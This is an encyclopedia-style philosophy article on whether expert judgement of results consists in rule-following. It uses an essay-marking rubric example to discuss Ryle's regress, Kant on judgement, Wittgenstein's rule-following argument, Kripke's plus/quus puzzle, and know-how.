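# Expert judgement of results and rule-following

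## What is it to judge a result, and what is it to follow a rule?

Expert judgement is the ability of an experienced practitioner to tell good work from bad. A practitioner is someone, such as a baker, physician, mathematician or philosophy teacher, who takes part in a skilled activity and judges work in it. The result is what the activity produces, such as a loaf, a diagnosis, a proof or an essay. Philosophers disagree about whether practitioners judge results by following rules, and much of the disagreement goes back to two mid-twentieth-century writers. Gilbert Ryle (1945), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, argued that knowing how to do something does not reduce to knowing facts about it. Ludwig Wittgenstein, in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), asked what it is to follow a rule.

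Suppose a philosophy examiner has two essays on the old puzzle of whether a ship is still the same ship after sailors replace every plank, one at a time. She marks them with a rubric, a written list of criteria with marks attached.

| | Understanding | Argument | Clarity | Covers both sides | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay A | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Essay B | 5 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 15 |

Each criterion carries 0 to 5 marks. Essay A presents the cases for "yes" and "no" and argues competently for "yes". Essay B spends almost no time on either case because it shows that the two parties mean different things by "same" and so have nothing to disagree about. Essay A scores higher on the rubric, but the examiner thinks Essay B is better. Suppose also that the department wrote the rubric to pick out the better essay, and that the candidates never saw it.

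If the exam paper had told candidates to cover both sides, A could be the better exam answer and B the better piece of philosophy, and the two verdicts would not conflict. Löwenstein (2017), in *Know-how as Competence*, gives a similar example in which he criticises a girl in a park for moving her rook diagonally, then learns that she is playing draughts with chess pieces. Her move is illegal in chess but clever in draughts. The candidates were given no such instruction, however, so both verdicts are about the same thing and at least one of them is wrong. The examiner's may be wrong, because people do fall for cleverness.

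### Standards, criteria and procedures

Judging a result is different from checking the steps that led to it. Suppose a university department asks students to hand in a plan, a reading list and a first draft along with their essay. A clerk who hasn't read the essay can confirm that the other three arrived, but the essay may still be poor. Another student may skip the plan, write the essay in a night and still produce a good one.

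The clerk checks whether the candidate carried out a procedure, which is a sequence of specified steps that someone can go through without deciding whether the result is good. The historian Lorraine Daston described an unusually pure case in an interview with Desai-Geller, *What Are Rules For?* During the French Revolution, Gaspard de Prony needed hundreds of thousands of logarithms recomputed. He divided the work into steps that required only addition and subtraction, and recruited unemployed servants from aristocratic households, who could do them without knowing what makes a table of logarithms good.

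Only part of marking with a rubric is procedural. An examiner can add four marks by following a rule, but to give an argument 5 rather than 4, she has to judge how good the argument is, which is a smaller version of her original question about the whole piece of work.

The items on the rubric are criteria, which are stated features by which to assess a result. A standard is whatever makes results of a kind better or worse, whether or not anyone has written it down. Someone can judge by a standard without being able to state any criteria. Ryle (1949), in *The Concept of Mind*, describes a wit who knows how to make good jokes and detect bad ones but can't cite any maxim by which he does it. There is still a standard for his jokes, since some are better than others. If standards were nothing more than criteria, the examiner's complaint about B would make no sense, because B's score of 15 would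 already be a complete assessment.

She might try to fix the rubric by changing the weights. If the last criterion counts for *w* times its marks, A gets 12 + 4*w* and B gets 14 + *w*, so B comes out ahead whenever *w* is less than two-thirds. But the new weight applies to every other essay too, including those that deserved to lose marks because they left out one side through ignorance or bias. She also can't work out the right weight by arithmetic. Löwenstein finds the same problem when comparing chess players. One grandmaster has won five matches out of five and another seven out of eight, and it isn't clear which record is better, because judging that takes expertise that counting wins does not.

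Some requirements determine whether a person is engaged in an activity at all, and others determine how well they are doing it. Löwenstein calls the rules for legal moves in chess minimal norms and the strategic rules evaluative norms. Stolz (2012), in *G. Ryle on Intelligence Concepts and Its Implications for Practical Pursuits*, draws a similar distinction for school subjects such as physical education and woodwork. An essay has to address the question before anyone can ask how good an answer it is. Löwenstein doubts that the distinction is sharp, because children who have misunderstood how the rook moves still seem to be playing chess. The hard cases for expert judgement mostly involve evaluative norms, as when people agree that an essay addresses the question but disagree about its quality.

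### Conforming and following

To conform to a rule is to do what it requires, for whatever reason, while to follow it is to do so because the rule guides one's action. Suppose a tired colleague gives every script 4, 4, 4, 4. His marks for Essay A conform to the rubric, but he hasn't followed it. This would show in his marks for Essay B, where the rubric requires different ones.

Ryle distinguishes satisfying criteria from applying them. A well-regulated clock keeps good time and a well-drilled circus seal performs its tricks flawlessly, but he calls neither intelligent, because they only satisfy criteria. On Ryle's account, a person who applies criteria is ready to detect and correct lapses, to repeat and improve on successes, and to learn from the example of others. The difference therefore may not be visible in any single performance, but it shows up across many performances and in what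 the person does after a mistake.

*Following according to a rule is FUNDAMENTAL to our language-game*, a 2024 article on Wittgenstein, argues that following a rule really is different from merely acting in accord with it, but that any account of following a rule is circular. If that is right, the colleague and the examiner still differ, but examples like theirs are the best way to explain how, because any definition of "guides" would already assume the idea of following a rule.

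Some things, such as digestion in Löwenstein's example, can go well or badly without any guidance of this kind. A physiologist may understand the function of digestion thoroughly, but she doesn't use that understanding to digest her lunch. Most people would suppose that an examiner's verdicts are different, because if she had understood less about what makes an essay good, she would have ranked the two essays differently or had no view.

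### Three senses of "rule"

Much of the argument over whether experts follow rules is hard to assess because writers use "rule" in three senses.

A rule can be an instruction to carry out, such as "add the four marks" or "have a second examiner read every script". It can also be a stated criterion, such as "a good essay covers both sides", which gives the examiner something to look for but may leave the looking to her. Philosophers sometimes speak of a rule wherever there is any difference between correct and incorrect, even if nobody has put the difference into words. Simon Blackburn, whom Löwenstein quotes, wrote that he intended "no particular theoretical implications" in talking of rules; his topic was just that people can apply a term correctly or incorrectly. Discussions of Wittgenstein often use a sense nearly as wide. In the summary on PhilPapers' *rule following* page, a rule is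 anything, including an intention or a request, that people can follow, that can help to explain what they do, and that their actions can accord or conflict with.

Whether the examiner followed a rule when she put B first depends on what "rule" means. If a rule is an instruction, she didn't follow it, because she was told to add up the marks and A had the higher total. If a rule is a stated criterion, she didn't follow one on her rubric, though she might state another if pressed. In the widest sense, there was certainly a rule, provided that her verdict can be right or wrong. Two people could therefore agree on everything she did and still disagree about whether she was following rules.

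Ryle held that a person who knows how to cook omelettes or persuade juries performs in a way governed by "principles, rules, canons, standards or criteria", and added that for most purposes it doesn't matter which word we use. Rietveld (2008), in *Situated normativity*, studied experts who act well without deliberating, and wrote that a craftsman's appreciation of an object is "normative without being (explicitly or implicitly) guided by rules". Löwenstein points out that the two share a good deal, even though they differ on whether rules govern skilled performance. Rietveld accepts that there is a difference between better and worse in the particular situation, which is all that Ryle's loose list requires. But Rietveld takes "rule" to imply that the craftsman represents a proposition to himself and applies it. Ryle rejects that picture too, and denied that a chef must recite recipes to himself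 before he can cook.

Löwenstein rightly cautions that vocabulary may explain only part of the disagreement. Even if both men agreed on what "rule" means, the question would remain of how anything can guide an action that nobody thought about. Ryle would not let his opponents settle it by calling the rules "implicit". He called that move a "shuffle", since a person might acknowledge any number of maxims, implicitly or otherwise, and still play foolishly.

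### Thin and thick rules

Some written rules leave far more than others to the person applying them. In *Clues to a Hidden History*, the opening chapter of *Rules*, Daston (2022) calls the extremes thin and thick. A thin rule is fully specified and doesn't invite discretion, which suits a world in which the rule-maker can foresee every case. A thick rule comes with examples, caveats and exceptions, and applying it well takes experience. *When to Break the Rules*, a review of the book in Law & Liberty, gives rules of strategy in chess and war as examples of thick rules.

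The rubric's last criterion could be written as a thin rule or a thick one. A thin version would give 2 marks for mentioning each side and 1 more for giving them equal space. Under a thick version, an essay should normally cover both sides, but may not need to if it shows the question to be confused. This version would come with two sample scripts and a warning about candidates who call a question confused because they can't answer it. B might then get 4 instead of 1, which would give it 18 and first place. But the examiner would have to tell an essay that shows a question to be confused from one that only claims it is, and she couldn't do that from the wording alone. The reviewer of Daston's book in the Sydney Review of Books makes the general point that thick rules included their own exceptions, yet could never be so thick as to replace experience.

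Daston treats thick and thin rules as the ends of a spectrum, and she distinguishes a rule's wording from how rigidly people apply it and how wide a range of cases it covers. That distinction seems right, because an examiner could apply a thick rule rigidly by treating the two sample scripts as the only permitted exceptions.

Daston says that "rule" once meant a model or paradigm, as well as a tool of calculation or a law, and that this meaning, which is easy to miss today, survived until the end of the eighteenth century. An exam board that sends its examiners one excellent script and asks them to mark by comparison is using a rule in this sense, though it has stated no criterion. People who deny that experts follow rules usually have thin rules in mind, and their denial is much less plausible for models. Daston also suggests that philosophers could hardly have asked whether anyone can follow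 a rule without interpreting it until the algorithm had become the typical rule. Even if she is right about when the question arose, it still needs an answer.

In *Three Views on Expertise*, the psychologist Fernand Gobet (2017) compares theories of chess skill that disagree about how far experts follow rules. Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus say that beginners follow rules and experts don't. Montero and Evans say that experts follow them consciously, using heuristics such as "Control the centre". Gobet's own theory with Chassy falls in between: some expert knowledge is intuitive, and players come to apply some rules unconsciously after first learning them in words. The two sides partly mean different things by "rule", since the Dreyfus brothers are thinking of context-free rules, while "Control the centre" has exceptions and can clash with other good advice. But they also disagree in substance,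 because Hubert Dreyfus held that a master may have no reasons to give for a move, while Montero and Evans hold that experts can justify their decisions.

### Know-how and knowledge of facts

Know-how is knowledge of how to do something, and what it consists in is disputed. It is usually contrasted with knowledge of facts, or knowing *that* something is the case. The phrase "know how" doesn't always refer to know-how, since knowing how tall someone is means knowing a fact. Know-how can be theoretical as well as practical, since people know how to solve equations. English also blurs a second difference, which Gobet reports from Christopher Winch's study of bricklaying qualifications. "She knows how to do it" can mean that she can do it (*savoir faire* in French) or that she can explain how people do it (*savoir comment faire*). Judging is itself an activity that people know how to do well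 or badly, and Ryle lists "a good examiner" alongside the expert cook and the good general. An examiner may be able to judge without being able to explain how people judge.

Intellectualism is the view that know-how is a kind of knowledge of facts. On this view, the examiner knows facts about good essays that a novice doesn't, even if she has never stated them. Ryle's best-known reply, a regress argument, is that if applying a rule always required a further rule, nobody could ever apply one. Löwenstein holds that know-how requires knowledge of facts, understanding and actual ability, and that none of these is enough alone.

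How does the examiner know that B is better, if she does? There are four possible answers. She may apply rules without noticing. Her understanding of the standard may guide her, which Löwenstein calls normative guidance. She may perceive the quality of the essay without using criteria. Or she may often be less reliable than a rule would be, and her confidence in B may be poor evidence that B is better.

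## Could rules settle how every standard is to be applied?

If the examiner who preferred Essay B was applying rules without noticing, the department could in principle discover those rules and add them to the rubric. But philosophers since the eighteenth century have argued that rules alone can't settle how every standard is to be applied. A rule makes no difference until somebody uses it, and a second rule about how to use the first doesn't help someone who can't use rules. These arguments don't show that nobody could ever write down what makes an essay good.

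### Amending the rubric

Suppose the department amends its last criterion, so that an essay must cover both sides unless it justifies leaving one out. The examiner now has to decide whether Essay B justifies its omission. She can't tell from the amendment, so the department adds a note, taken from the thick version of the criterion, that an essay justifies an omission if it shows that the question is confused.

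The department then receives Essay C, which says only that it all depends on what you mean by "same". To exclude it, the department adds that an essay shows a question to be confused only if it identifies two meanings of a key word and gives evidence that each party relies on a different one. This rules out Essay C, which gives no evidence. But Essay B's evidence is an interpretation of what the two parties usually say, and the examiner has to decide whether that interpretation is fair.

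The notes were useful because without them C might not have been penalised. But each note gave the examiner a new word to apply: first "justifies", then "shows", then "evidence". The department could keep adding notes, and would probably stop once its examiners agreed about the scripts they were marking.

It could also stop by adding a quite different note that allows an omission if the essay spends at least 300 words on the meaning of a word in the question. A clerk could apply that note, but he would reward a candidate who padded out 300 words on "plank" and penalise B if it made its point in 200. So a note can fail because applying it takes the judgement it was meant to replace, or because it is easy to apply but picks out the wrong essays. Regress arguments are about how rules are applied, so they do not bear directly on whether an easily applied rule would pick out the right essays.

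### Kant on the power of judgement

In *The Analytic of Principles*, part of his *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), Immanuel Kant distinguishes the understanding, which supplies rules, from the power of judgement, which a person uses to tell whether something falls under a given rule.

1. To use a rule, a person has to tell which cases fall under it.
2. General instructions for telling this would be a further rule.
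3. Because it is a rule, that further rule also takes judgement to use.
4. So instruction in rules can't by itself give anyone the power of judgement.

Kant concludes that judgement is a talent that people can practise but nobody can teach. Physicians, judges and rulers may know the rules of their field well enough to teach them and still make mistakes when applying them to a case. Kant says they may lack natural judgement, or they may not have had enough training through examples and actual practice.

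In a footnote, Kant goes further and says that a lack of judgement is what people ordinarily call stupidity, and that it has no remedy. The regress doesn't support the second claim. Even if further rules can't supply judgement, people may be able to acquire it in some other way, and Kant's remark about insufficient practice suggests that they do.

He thought that examples sharpen judgement and that people without much natural talent can never do without them. He called them the "go-cart" of judgement, after the frame in which infants learned to walk. But he also thought that an example seldom fits its rule exactly, and that people who rely on examples get used to treating rules as formulas and stop thinking about the principle. An examiner whose only example of a justified omission was B might start looking for essays about ambiguous words, and miss one that justified its omission in some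 other way.

Kant also limited the argument to general logic, which ignores what a piece of reasoning is about. He thought that transcendental logic, his study of concepts that apply to all experience, such as cause and substance, could specify in advance the cases to which its rules apply, and he made a similar exception for mathematics.

### Ryle's regress

Ryle used a similar argument against what he called the intellectualist legend, the view that an action is intelligent because the agent first thinks of a rule and then acts on it.

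1. Suppose that an act is intelligent only if a prior act of considering a rule guides it.
2. Considering a rule is itself something that people do intelligently or stupidly.
3. Considering a rule stupidly wouldn't make the resulting act intelligent, so the prior act has to be intelligent too.
4. By the supposition, that prior act needs another before it, and so on without end.
5. Nobody could then ever begin to act intelligently. People do act intelligently, so the supposition is false.

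He compares this to borrowing: if nobody had any money, nobody could get a loan.

*Ryle on the Explanatory Role of Knowledge How* (Small 2017) identifies two places where the regress arises in *The Concept of Mind*. A person has to select a suitable maxim from the thousands she knows, and then apply it suitably to the situation. Our examiner knows plenty of maxims about essays, most of them irrelevant to B. If she needed a rule for picking the relevant one, she would have to pick that rule as well. Once she has the right maxim, she still has to see what it implies for this essay.

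Ryle's examples are about people who have the rules but can't use them. A clever chess player might tell a stupid opponent every tactical maxim he can think of. The opponent could memorise them all and still play badly, because he didn't think of the right maxim when he needed it or didn't see how to apply it. In another example, which Ryle takes from Lewis Carroll, a pupil understands an argument's premises and conclusion but can't see that the conclusion follows. His teacher adds the premise that if the others are true, so is the conclusion. The pupil accepts this and still doesn't see it, and more premises of the same kind won't help. He lacks the ability to move from premises to a conclusion, and Ryle says that knowing a rule of inference consists in being able to make such moves.

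The regress shows that people can act intelligently without first considering a rule, and that at some point they have to act this way. It doesn't follow that no rule governs what they do, or that nobody could state the rule. Ryle himself thought it was "always possible in principle, if not in practice" to explain why a skilled person tends to succeed. Izaak Walton did this for fishing, Mrs Beeton for cooking and Aristotle for reasoning, each by extracting principles from the work of people who already had the skill.

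Ryle thought that principles of this sort were useful mainly to learners. He called them "banisters for toddlers", and said that technical rules help only the half-trained. This seems too strong, because the regress shows only that experts can't need a rule at every step, and they could still often be better off with one. Ryle partly concedes this when he allows that a generally conscientious person who is puzzled about what to do may remind himself of maxims. An experienced examiner at the end of a long day might do the same.

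### Can knowledge guide an act without being consulted?

Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson replied to Ryle in 2001. In *Practical Knowledge and Linguistic Competence*, Waights Hickman reports that they reject the assumption that starts the regress, which is that a person must contemplate what she knows before she can use it. Stanley later supported their view with an example from Carl Ginet, who knows that he can open a door by turning the knob and pushing. Ginet uses this knowledge automatically as he leaves the room, without saying anything to himself about the knob.

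Perhaps the examiner knows as a fact that an essay may leave out one side if it shows the question to be confused, and reading B triggers this knowledge. She doesn't do the triggering, so she can't do it stupidly, and no intelligent act has to come before it. If that is right, she can be guided by a rule without starting a regress.

Small replies that this leaves out what Ryle wanted to explain. A woman may know that she could open a door by hand, by kicking it or by ordering a subordinate to do it, though some of these would be stupid in the circumstances. Even if she sensibly decides to turn the knob, she may misjudge her strength and rip it off. Knowing that each method works doesn't explain why she picks a good one or carries it out well. Stanley says that automatic mechanisms apply the knowledge to the situation, but Small argues that the intelligence of the choice then doesn't belong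 to the woman. He borrows a comparison from Harry Frankfurt, who points out that a mechanism guides a person's pupils as they widen in fading light, and we wouldn't say that the person widened them.

It isn't clear that this objection brings the regress back. Stanley may need to explain why the choice is the agent's own, but he could still be right that no endless series of acts came before it. Julia Tanney raises a related objection that is harder to avoid in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Problems in Contemporary Work on Knowing-How and Knowing-That* (2026). If some preconscious mechanism does the work, she argues, its success remains mysterious. Suppose essays B and C both say that the answer depends on the meaning of "same", and the examiner's knowledge about confused questions should be triggered by B and not by C. Saying that it is triggered appropriately just restates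 that she can tell the essays apart.

Yuri Cath and Stanley reply instead that Ryle was attacking a view about intelligent action, not the view that know-how is knowledge of facts. Someone can hold that the examiner's know-how consists of facts she knows without holding that she reviews them before she acts. Small agrees about the target, but thinks that intelligent action was Ryle's real subject and that his critics have mistaken his discussion of it for a step towards a thesis about knowledge.

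Waights Hickman explains why the regress can't settle the dispute about know-how. She argues that it really shows that propositions don't apply themselves, which is as true of plain factual knowledge as of know-how. In Ryle's own example, someone can recite the distance from Oxford to Henley from a list, but when told how far Nettlebed is from Henley, he can't work out Nettlebed's distance from Oxford. Ryle says that such a person no longer really knows the distance to Henley. If knowing any fact includes being able to use it, an intellectualist can accept the regress and still say that know-how is knowledge of facts. This doesn't establish whether the intellectualist is right about what the examiner knows.

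### Wittgenstein's pupil

Unlike Ryle's chess player and Carroll's pupil, the pupil in Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* may not be slow. His teacher has taught him to write out series of numbers on orders such as "+2", and has tested him up to 1000. When she asks him to continue the "+2" series past 1000, he writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012. She objects, and he says that he went on in the same way as before. Wittgenstein suggests that "+2" naturally means to this pupil what other people would express by telling him to start with steps of 2 and make the steps larger by 2 after each thousand. Repeating the old examples won't correct him, since they fit his understanding as well as hers.

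The teacher may protest that she meant her pupil to write 1002 after 1000. Wittgenstein agrees that she did. But she didn't think of that step when she gave the order, let alone of writing 100036 after 100034. If she says that she meant him to write the next number but one after every number, she and the pupil disagree about what follows from that sentence.

The argument that Wittgenstein draws from cases like this runs roughly as follows.

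1. On some interpretation, anything the pupil writes accords with the order.
2. An interpretation just replaces one expression of the rule with another, and people can interpret the new one in different ways too.
3. So if an interpretation always had to settle what accords with a rule, anything would accord with it and anything would conflict with it, and there would be no such thing as getting it right or wrong.
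4. But people do get it right or wrong.
5. So there must be a way of grasping a rule that isn't an interpretation of it, and it shows in what people call obeying the rule and going against it in actual cases.

Wittgenstein illustrates this way of grasping a rule with a signpost. People learn through training to react to it in a certain way, but that only explains how they came to do so. He adds that a person goes by a signpost only if there is a regular use of signposts, a custom. Following a rule is a practice, and a person can think he is following one when he isn't.

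Some rubrics settle more than others, and the argument about interpretation is consistent with that. Wittgenstein describes two ordinary senses in which a formula can determine the steps people take. In the first, people with the right training all get the same *y* when they work out *y* = *x*² for a given *x*. In the second, a formula like *y* = *x*² fixes a value for *y* given *x*, whereas one like *y* ≠ *x*² does not. "Add the four marks" resembles the first formula. "An essay should normally cover both sides" is closer to the second, since two well-trained examiners could both accept it and give different marks.

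### Plus and quus

Saul Kripke turned the pupil's case into a more radical problem in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). He presented it as Wittgenstein's argument as it had struck him, and allowed that Wittgenstein might not have approved of how he put it. Verheggen's summary in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40* begins with someone who has only added numbers smaller than 57. Asked for 68 + 57, he says 125. A sceptic tells him that he should say 5, because by "+" he has always meant "quus", where *x* quus *y* is the sum of *x* and *y* if both are smaller than 57, and 5 otherwise.

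| Numbers | Plus | Quus |
|---|---|---|
| 12 and 10 | 22 | 22 |
| 56 and 56 | 112 | 112 |
| 57 and 1 | 58 | 5 |
| 68 and 57 | 125 | 5 |

Everything he has done so far fits both columns. He can't reply that he told himself to say 125 in this case, because he had never considered it. He wants to say that he is applying the same function as before, but his past answers don't settle which function that was. "In the past I gave myself only a finite number of examples," Kripke writes in a passage quoted in Sider's *Kripke on Wittgenstein*.

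According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein*, the sceptic wants to know what fact about him makes it true that he meant plus, and that fact must also justify his saying 125 now. The sceptic isn't accusing him of bad arithmetic or a bad memory. One of the roughly ten candidates Kripke considers is that he learned to add by putting a heap of *x* marbles together with a heap of *y* marbles and counting them all. But the sceptic can ask whether by "count" he meant "quount", which gives the usual number unless the heaps were too big, in which case it gives 5. This is the same problem the department had with its notes, but in arithmetic, where nobody thought it existed.

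Another candidate is his disposition to answer 125. Kripke has three objections to this. People's dispositions are finite, so they also fit a function that matches addition for every number a person could handle in a lifetime and gives 5 after that. People are also disposed to make mistakes. Someone who regularly says that 6 + 5 is 10 and 6 + 6 is 11 is adding badly, but if his dispositions fix what he means, he is correctly computing something else. Most importantly, a disposition is a fact about what a person will say, and the question was what he ought to say.

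These objections also count against inferring the standard for essays from an examiner's past marks. If she tends to overrate cleverness, that tendency would become part of the standard.

### The community's agreement

Kripke, in an answer he also attributes to Wittgenstein, accepts that there is no such fact and denies that ordinary talk of meaning needs one. People are entitled to say that Jones means plus by "plus" if his answers agree with theirs in enough cases. It is a brute fact that people agree at all. A man who had lived alone on an island since birth would have nobody to disagree with him, so whatever seemed right to him would be right, and it would make no sense to say that he had followed a rule.

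According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker objected in 1984 that Wittgenstein never accepted the paradox and meant it to expose a misunderstanding. The text supports this reading, since Wittgenstein refers to a misunderstanding immediately after stating the paradox. They also argue that a practice requires regular action on many occasions but not necessarily by many people, so the man on the island could have one.

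Simon Blackburn's objection is more damaging, because it holds even if Kripke read Wittgenstein correctly. A community also has only finitely many dispositions, so its members' agreement fits both addition and a function that differs from addition only for numbers beyond their reach. And if a person alone can't distinguish what is right from what seems right to him, it is hard to see how a community can do so when something seems right to all its members. Wright (1984) likewise holds that, on objective meaning, the community "ultimately fares no better" than the private individual.

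Examiners can face a realistic version of this problem. Suppose that in forty earlier scripts, every candidate who was justified in leaving out a side also announced that he was doing so. One examiner took the amended criterion to require an announcement and the other didn't, yet they gave the same marks on all forty. B makes no announcement, so now they disagree. Their past agreement fits both interpretations, just as past sums fit both plus and quus. But nobody is seriously tempted by quus, whereas both of these interpretations are sensible, and the examiners can argue about which better suits the criterion's purpose.

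So agreement is less useful for checking examiners than for checking people who are adding up. Almost everyone says that 68 + 57 is 125, and anyone who says 5 stands out at once. Experienced examiners may well disagree about B, and then there is no common answer to check either side against. If they all agreed, that would be a reason to think they meant the same thing by "justifies", but they might still all be wrong about B.

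### Machines

A pocket calculator doesn't seem to have any of these difficulties. Given 68 and 57 to add, it displays 125. Engineers have built the steps into it, so it adds without interpreting the rule for addition or consulting a second rule about how to use the first. If a machine can carry out a rule this way, perhaps rules can settle their own application.

The calculator does show that carrying out a rule needn't involve an endless series of consultations. Ryle could accept this, since his regress is about intelligent acts, and he would class the calculator with the clock and the circus seal, which perform well without intelligence. Kant would have more trouble, because he says that a rule demands judgement just because it is a rule. He might reply that before pressing the keys, someone still has to recognise that this is a case for adding.

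Wittgenstein says that people talk as though a machine's future movements were all in it from the start, and forget that its parts might bend, break off or melt. Suppose the calculator has a worn contact and displays 5. Its owner will say that it has gone wrong, not that it was computing quus. He can say this only because he has some idea of what the machine is supposed to do, which he didn't get from watching what it does. Kripke's sceptic also considers calculators, and rejects them as an answer to his problem. The point about finite dispositions applies to them directly, because any actual calculator can add only finitely many pairs of numbers before it wears out.

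Even without that problem, a machine can apply the wrong rule as easily as the right one. It could apply the 300-word note to a thousand scripts in a second and would reward every padded paragraph about planks.

### Using a code and writing one

A standard is codifiable if someone could state it fully in rules that a person without the expertise could apply. There are good reasons to think the regress shows only that using a code is not itself a matter of consulting a code. This conclusion is weaker than the claim that the standard for philosophy essays is not codifiable.

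The most direct reason to reject the stronger conclusion is that the same argument applies to arithmetic and logic. Kripke's example is addition, and Carroll's pupil is stuck on a single step of logic. If the argument showed that nobody could codify the standard for essays, it would also show that nobody could codify the standard for sums. But de Prony did codify the standard for sums, well enough for his unemployed servants to work from it. So the argument can't reveal anything special about judging essays.

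Every chain of rules ends with something that people can do without a further rule. Applying "add the four marks" takes an ability that almost any adult has, while applying "unless it justifies leaving one out" takes what the examiner learned over years of reading philosophy. The regress shows that some such ability is always needed, but not that it must be the expert's. The department might or might not be able to find a set of notes that a clerk could apply and that would rank essays as a good examiner does. To find out, it would have to look at essays and what makes them good, rather than think about rules in general.

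Some philosophers appeal to novelty to support the stronger conclusion. As Waights Hickman presents their argument, know-how prepares a person for endlessly varied situations, and no finite number of propositions could provide for all of them in advance. She replies that a general proposition can cover any number of cases that nobody has thought about. The short order "+2", for example, covers every even number. So opponents of codification can't rely on variety alone, and have to show that good essays have nothing in common that anyone could express in terms a novice would understand. John McDowell has defended a claim of this kind about virtue, but his argument relies on premises about virtue.

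Even the weaker conclusion implies that an examiner differs from a novice in more than the length of the rubric in her head, because the novice could memorise the same rubric and be no better off than Ryle's chess player. So a department that wants its examiners to agree has to do more than write notes; it also has to give new examiners scripts to mark and correct their mistakes. This is roughly the training that both Kant and Ryle recommend.

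But the examiner can't use any of this to defend her preference for B. If a colleague reads the same notes and prefers A, the rules don't settle which of them is right.

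## What does someone know who can tell good results from bad?

If the examiner is right to prefer B, and not by luck, she has something that the department's notes didn't give her. Ryle would have called it know-how. He thought that someone who knows how to do a thing usually meets the criteria for doing it well, and also applies those criteria. Philosophers since Ryle have disagreed about what applying them involves. Some say that the person has to understand the standard, some that they have to know certain facts, and some that their success has to come from their competence.

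### What a good record leaves out

In *The Concept of Mind*, Ryle asks whether a soldier who hits the bull's-eye was lucky or skilled. The shot alone can't settle this. A skilled soldier can do it again when the wind picks up or the target moves, and if his second shot misses, the next few will probably land closer. He can also tell the man beside him how to allow for the wind.

Katherine Hawley added two cases in *Success and Knowledge-How* (2003), both of which Löwenstein discusses. Shelley wants to bake a cake and throws together whatever she finds in the kitchen cupboard, which happens to be flour, sugar, butter and eggs. The cake is passable. Sally is out walking when an avalanche hits her. She mistakes the snow for water and makes swimming motions, which is the way to escape an avalanche. Hawley says Sally doesn't know how to escape avalanches, because she got out only through two failings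 that cancelled each other. She had no idea what to do in an avalanche, and she didn't realise she was in one.

A longer record of results would show that Shelley doesn't know how, because she would fail with a cupboard of lentils and mustard. Sally is a harder case, because she would escape every avalanche if she made the same mistake each time, yet it would still be odd to say that she knew how to escape.

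An examiner could have a perfect record without being able to tell good essays from bad. Suppose he ranks essays by length, and in the ten pairs he has marked so far, the longer essay was also the better one. His colleagues can reasonably rule out luck, because someone tossing a coin would have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right. But he will make a mistake, without noticing it, as soon as the shorter essay is the better one.

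Ryle's clock and circus seal don't succeed by luck either, but neither is responsible for its performance, and Ryle kept the word "intelligent" for those who are. He drew the same distinction between someone who answers multiplication problems correctly by rote and someone who calculates the answers. Bäckström and Gustafsson (2017), in *Skill, Drill, and Intelligent Performance*, quote his example of a child who can recite her tables correctly from beginning to end. Ryle says that she has only begun to learn them. She also has to be able to say how many toes there are in a room of six people. She already knows that six tens are sixty, but she has to see that this answers the question about the toes.

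A poor record doesn't always count against someone either. Ryle requires only that a person who knows how to do a thing can succeed at it in normal situations. Löwenstein imagines a physician who regularly fails to cure an illness because she is ill and dizzy herself, short of medicine and working in the middle of a battle. She may still know perfectly well how to cure it. Löwenstein counts a situation as normal for an activity to the extent that nothing substantially impedes it. This seems right, but it makes excuses easy. An examiner who ranks badly can nearly always blame a noisy room or a late night, so her colleagues should check that she does better in a quiet room after a night's sleep.

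### Applying criteria

Ryle denied that a skilled person does what a drilled one does and adds some thinking. Small opens his article with Ryle's remark that applying criteria is an exercise of intelligence but "not a process of considering propositions". A clown who trips on purpose may move exactly as a clumsy man does. He performs a single act, a trip he has rehearsed and times to get a laugh, rather than tripping and separately thinking about it.

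This can make Ryle sound as if he thought skill was just a complicated pattern of behaviour, and Jason Stanley has read him that way. Bäckström and Gustafsson reply that Stanley misquotes a crucial passage. Stanley has Ryle attribute to his opponents the ordinary idea that a person who acts intelligently is thinking what he is doing. In the original, Ryle puts forward that idea himself and objects only to treating the thinking as a separate act that comes first. Kremer (2017), in *Ryle's "Intellectualist Legend" in Historical Context*, likewise places Ryle between the "intellectualists" and "anti-intellectualists" of the early twentieth century, and argues that he would have found the same mistaken picture of intelligence in both.

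Ryle distinguishes skill from mere habit by its connection with learning. Drill produces copies of earlier performances, while training enables the pupil to deal with cases the teacher never showed him. Bäckström and Gustafsson argue that a clown who tripped perfectly at his first attempt would not be a counterexample, because Ryle doesn't need every skilled person to have had lessons. On their reading, he means that we can sensibly ask how someone learned a skill, even if the answer is that he didn't have to, whereas the question makes no sense about a purely automatic response.

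Ryle also thought that people exercise the same know-how in many different ways. Someone who knows how to tie a clove hitch can also correct her own mistakes, teach a beginner, predict where his slip will lead, and infer from a faulty knot which error produced it. An examiner with comparable know-how might read Essay C and suspect that the candidate remembered a phrase from a lecture but forgot the argument. The colleague who ranks by length couldn't do that, however good his record was.

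Ryle also claimed that nobody can appraise a performance without some competence in giving one. Löwenstein disagrees. He cites Ellen Fridland's example of Bela Karolyi, who coached gold-medal-winning gymnasts but could never do what he taught them. Ryle himself mentions critics who wrote admirable rules of style in terrible prose. But Löwenstein thinks Ryle may be right about philosophy, since a commentator who can appreciate the force of Plato's arguments can already do part of what Plato did. So our examiner may need to be able to do some philosophy, although a gymnastics judge doesn't need to be able to do gymnastics.

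Even in philosophy, judging is a separate activity with its own standard. Löwenstein points out that what makes an assessment good depends partly on what makes the performance good and partly on things like how much time and information the assessor had. An examiner with ten minutes per script might do well by the standard for examiners and still misjudge a few scripts.

### Understanding and control

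Löwenstein's account of normative guidance depends on what it is to understand a standard. He says that to understand an activity is to be able to assess performances of it. He argues that this best explains why understanding and the ability to assess both come in degrees, involve some factual knowledge, and are compatible with some false beliefs about the subject.

A chess player who can tell good results from bad can look at a move and tell that it was good, or look at a position and tell which move would be good. Neither requires many words. Ryle's sailor boy can tie complicated knots and can see when someone else ties one clumsily, but he probably couldn't describe how to tie them. He may just point at a knot and say "that one is wrong". Löwenstein still counts this as knowledge of a fact. He adds that many professional athletes seem to misdescribe how they catch a ball, though they may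 still be able to recognise a good catch.

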